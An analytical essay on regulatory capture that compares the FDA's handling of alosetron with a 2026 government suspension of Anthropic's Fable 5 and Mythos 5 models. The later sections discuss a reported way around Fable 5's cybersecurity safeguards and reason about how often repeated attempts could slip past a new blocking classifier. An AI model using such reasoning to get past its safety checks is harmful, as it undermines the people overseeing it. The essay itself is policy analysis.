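Thousands of patients protested after the withdrawal, many by e-mail. Two groups led the campaign. One was the International Foundation for Functional Gastrointestinal Disorders, whose principal funder was the drug's maker. The other, the Lotronex Action Group, looked independent, and Patient Focused Medicines Development's *How patients’ voices can change drug approval* traces it to an online self-help community. *The "Emergent Patient-Industry Complex" and Regulatory Capture* (Brody, 2011), summarising a study by the sociologists Courtney Davis and John Abraham, reports that one FDA insider suspected the industry was behind the group, but nobody proved a connection.

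A funded group can still represent its members honestly. One woman, whose illness was real, told the 2002 panel that she had put on a diaper and taken four anti-diarrhoea pills so that she could speak for a few minutes. But the panel heard an unbalanced sample of patients. Brody notes that nobody who had nearly died of ischaemic colitis testified, although two lawyers for injured patients spoke.

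E-mails obtained by the Los Angeles Times are unusually direct evidence that the company also negotiated privately with the FDA. In April 2001 Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, told her aides about a call with a GlaxoSmithKline executive who worried that an advisory panel might disagree with "what we have negotiated". She agreed that this was "a real liability". A week later another company official asked which advisers might attend, and one of Woodcock's aides told him that the FDA would work with the company on the agenda and the questions. Officials expected the panel to advise on how the drug should return, without a vote on whether it should.

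In February, Woodcock had also written to a supporter of the drug that the most important thing patients could do was make their voices heard. So some of the pressure on the FDA came from a campaign that one of its own leaders had encouraged.

Horton had heard about some of this before the e-mails appeared in the press. In May 2001 he accused the drug centre of having become "the servant of industry". He wrote that senior officials had intimidated scientists who doubted the drug and shut them out of discussions. He thought the deeper cause was a 1992 law under which drug companies paid $329 million in fees, letting the agency hire almost 700 more medical officers. He also blamed pressure from Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Medical Journal Blasts FDA on Lotronex*.

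Horton said he spoke out because The Lancet had published one of the trials that supported the drug. That also gave him a reason to distance his journal from the drug, but the e-mails support his claim that officials and the company were settling terms in private.

Five FDA officials replied to him in The Lancet that summer (Galson, Kweder and colleagues, 2001, *The FDA and The Lancet*). In its letter to patients the following January, the agency said it had tried to apply the same standards as for other diseases. GlaxoSmithKline called the claim of a private back channel "untrue and very misleading", and said most of its meetings with the agency had been between scientific teams. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain the call between Woodcock and the executive.

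By January 2002 the FDA was telling patients that the panel would help it decide "if and under what terms" the drug might return. Officials had expected to keep the panel from considering whether the drug should return, but that question was apparently open again. The publicity may have reopened it, although new safety data had also come in.

### Capture or a victory for patients

The fourth question has a good answer for alosetron because the FDA's position before the campaign is on record. *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* (Woodcock, 2000) explains that the agency had offered restricted sale as an alternative to withdrawal. The company had refused. Brody reports Davis and Abraham's finding that the offer was quite close to the 2002 terms. So the campaign probably wasn't why the FDA adopted the idea of a restricted return. It may have done more to keep the negotiations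 going and to persuade the company to accept limits that one of its executives had called "no-gos".

The final terms were also bad for the company. It had hoped for a drug worth $5 billion, according to Brody, but ended up with sales of about $100 million a year. A company that had captured its regulator would probably have got a better deal.

The missing safeguards are harder to explain innocently. The company left them out of its plan, FDA staff noticed, and the final programme still lacked several. This could have been weak capture, or a judgment that a woman living hours from the nearest gastroenterologist should be able to get the drug. To tell which, a reviewer would need the drafts of the programme and the reason for each deletion. Brody says that superiors overruled several FDA officers and took known critics off the case, which makes the innocent explanation less plausible but doesn't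 rule it out.

In September 2002 the BMJ published an article by the journalist Ray Moynihan whose title asked whether alosetron was a case of regulatory capture or a victory for patients' rights. The events fit both descriptions, because sick women and the company that funded one of their groups both wanted the drug back and got it. Abraham and Davis list patient demand, capture and sound risk management as possible explanations, but they question whether patient demand can be treated as independent of the industry. Under the test, the return itself wasn't capture on this evidence, but the loosened conditions may well have been.

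Later injuries can't show whether the FDA judged well in 2002, though both critics and defenders have cited them. Public Citizen reported eight cases of ischaemic colitis among an estimated 9,365 patients after the relaunch, or about nine per 10,000. Before the relaunch, there were 85 reports among 275,000 users, or about three per 10,000. The rate may have risen because the safeguards failed, or only because doctors who had promised to report injuries were doing so. In 2023 the FDA ended the last special restrictions, after finding that reports were stable and that severe outcomes hadn't increased since 2016.

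### The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The public record on the June 2026 controls is much thinner. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. President Trump had signed his executive order on frontier AI a week earlier. Officials told Anthropic that the release would be the order's first test, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

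Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order on the evening of Friday, June 12. The company switched off both models for everyone, not just foreign nationals, because it could not reliably check users' nationality.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* notes that Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power (Rozenshtein, 2026). Amazon stood to lose money from the suspension, which makes its report more credible. But it also builds its own AI models and sells cloud services to the government, so it had reasons to please officials. Amazon told Fox Business that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details, so outsiders can't tell whether it volunteered the report or officials asked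 for it. Amazon, which had made the report and had a stake in Anthropic, later helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence.

The two sides disagree about almost everything that happened on the first day. Much of what follows comes from anonymous sources, and all of it comes from people with a side to defend:

| Point in dispute | Government side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| The first call | The company brushed off the concerns | Officials gave no details and wanted Fable 5 withdrawn within 90 minutes |
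| Reaching Dario Amodei | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |
| The request | Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | It never refused to fix anything |
| The danger | Users could get something close to a working cyber weapon | The method turned up a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find |

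Phone records and the messages sent that Friday could settle the first three disputes, and a published test could settle the fourth. An outside reviewer should ask for the records, the messages and the test before deciding which side to believe.

Anthropic held daily virtual meetings with officials and sent senior technical staff to Washington. Security experts also published an open letter, a healthier form of pressure because anyone can read it and reply. On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30.

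Starting with selected institutions was sensible, but a four-day trial was too short to reveal much. The trial also tested Mythos 5 among approved organisations, whereas the disputed safeguards were in Fable 5.

### The new safeguard and Anthropic's promises

Anthropic's own *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of what changed. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests and blocks them. Anthropic says the classifier stopped the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

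The figure is less informative than it looks. Anthropic didn't say how many attempts it was based on, and it covers one known method, so it is weak evidence about the next one. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic answers that whatever got through wouldn't be detailed enough to help an attacker. That may be right, but it is a separate claim that needs its own test.

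The company also made four commitments to the government:

1. It would give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release.
2. It would quickly tell officials about serious ways round its safeguards, and share the fixes for independent testing.
3. It would set up teams for joint research with the government and supply computing power for government testing.
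4. It would work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for frontier developers.

The first two would help an evaluator find problems sooner. The third could make government testers depend on the company they test. The fourth lets Anthropic help write the standard that it and its rivals would have to meet. Anthropic also called for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, but none of these promises came with a published penalty for breaking it.

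### What the public record leaves open

Nobody can say with confidence what the public interest required in June, because no one had agreed on how serious a flaw had to be to justify a halt. Anthropic acknowledged this and proposed scoring a flaw by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find the method. Amazon's method would score low on the first measure if Anthropic is right that even its own small Haiku 4.5 model could reproduce the most worrying result, but high if the government's account is right. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the framework, and all three have a stake in how it treats a suspension.

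The second question is no easier to answer, because officials gave differing accounts of what would end the suspension. The order concerned access by foreign nationals. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The eventual fix was a better classifier, and foreign users got Fable 5 back along with everyone else. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it remained unclear which changes had met the department's concerns, particularly about foreign nationals. New evidence might have justified changing the condition, but the government should have explained the change.

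The public knows the result of CAISI's tests only from Anthropic, which said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that description applied to the old safeguards, it is unclear why the government needed to suspend the model. If the old ones were too weak despite that description, the phrase doesn't show that the new ones are adequate. A full report of the tests would give the number of attempts, the failures and the standard that CAISI applied, so readers could check whether Anthropic had summarised the result fairly.

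The public knows roughly who pressed to lift the halt, but nobody published a log of the daily meetings, so outsiders can't tell whether the company offered evidence, promises or something else.

The controls might have ended at about the same time even if Anthropic had sent nobody to Washington. Right after the suspension began, the official who spoke to Axios thought the conditions for lifting it might be met within the next few weeks. The controls ended on day 18, which fits an estimate made before most of the lobbying could have happened. Rozenshtein noted that the government also had its own reason to hurry, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. But "a few weeks" is a loose forecast, and it doesn't show whether officials would have insisted on a stronger fix without the lobbying.

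The innocent explanation is that a credible partner reported a flaw, officials acted quickly on incomplete evidence, and the company fixed the flaw. This fits the public facts at least as well as capture does, so a charge of capture over the June release is unproven. Officials could have made the charge much easier to judge by publishing CAISI's report and their reasons for lifting the controls.

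### Was the suspension itself political?

Some critics thought the government had misused the controls to punish a company it disliked. Transformer called the order arbitrary because it wasn't based on formal tests or agreed thresholds, and found it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or hostility. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon's blacklisting in court. After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans at first to restrict other models with similar abilities.

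Political misuse of a halt isn't capture unless an interested group pushed for it, but the five questions apply to starting a halt as well as ending one. If officials believed on June 12 that the method unlocked the model's full ability to carry out cyberattacks, a brief suspension to check was defensible. They could also have tested other public models on the same task that weekend. If those models had done equally well, as Anthropic later reported, keeping only Anthropic's models off the market would have removed little danger.

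Hegseth's remark shows that a senior official was pleased, but Lutnick's department issued the order, and a politician can be pleased by a decision that colleagues made for good reasons. The quick release is also evidence against a campaign to crush the company, because a government trying to do that could have kept the controls for months.

OpenAI's treatment is the best available comparison. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 began to return, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. This weakens the claim that officials were singling out Anthropic but doesn't rule it out. They restricted OpenAI two weeks after Anthropic, when critics had already accused them of unequal treatment, and they may have wanted to look fair.

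Anthropic received a legal order that took away a product its customers were already using, while OpenAI agreed to limit a launch. The government says Anthropic had refused a request, which would explain the harsher step, but Anthropic denies refusing. A fair comparison would need the same tests on both models and the conditions each had to meet before a full release, and neither is public. A request may also be harder to challenge than an order, because a company's agreement leaves a court little to review.

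If the suspension was unjustified, ending it quickly was in the public interest, however hard Anthropic lobbied. The concessions made to end it would then deserve more scrutiny than the decision to lift it. A company losing sales every day might promise free computing power or looser limits on military use to get its product back on the market. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic loosened its limits on military use in June, but an official who can end a halt at will has wide leverage to demand concessions. A published rule for ending halts, applied to every company, would leave less room for such bargains.

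### Reading the file

These questions can be answered only if someone keeps the records. Davis and Abraham relied on freedom-of-information requests and interviews with insiders, and published their study nine years after alosetron's return. For an AI halt, officials should have to preserve drafts, messages and test results from the first day. An auditor outside the deciding department, with access to the secret evidence, should answer the five questions within six months. It should publish a separate answer to each, including "cannot tell" where the evidence doesn't settle the question.

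The auditor can start with the signs below. Each also appears in honest decisions, so the last column lists what to rule out before treating the sign as evidence of capture.

| Warning sign | What it would look like in the file | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard disappears | Staff list five conditions, the final decision contains two, and no memo explains why | The missing ones were unworkable or would have shut out people with the greatest need |
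| Terms settled before the hearing | Messages about protecting a deal from the panel | Technical staff had to work out a fix that the panel could then judge |
| A narrower question for the panel | An early agenda asks whether to resume, and a later one asks only how | The law had already settled whether to resume |
| Critics leave the case | Reassignments soon after unfavourable memos | Routine rotation or a real conflict of interest |
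| A campaign with hidden backers | Similar letters from groups that the applicant or a rival funds | The funder supported people who already held that view |
| A new reason for the decision | The order cites foreign access, and the release cites a new safeguard | Testing revealed that the original worry was misplaced |
| Only the company describes the test | A press release quotes the evaluator, but there is no report | The details would help attackers, and a redacted report is on its way |
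| The date moves | The timetable changes the day after a private meeting | The evaluator finished early |
| Similar models get different treatment | One company faces an order and another a request, despite matching test results | One agreed to a fix and the other refused |
| A promise unrelated to the danger | The company offers investment or contract terms just before the release | The two negotiations happened to overlap |
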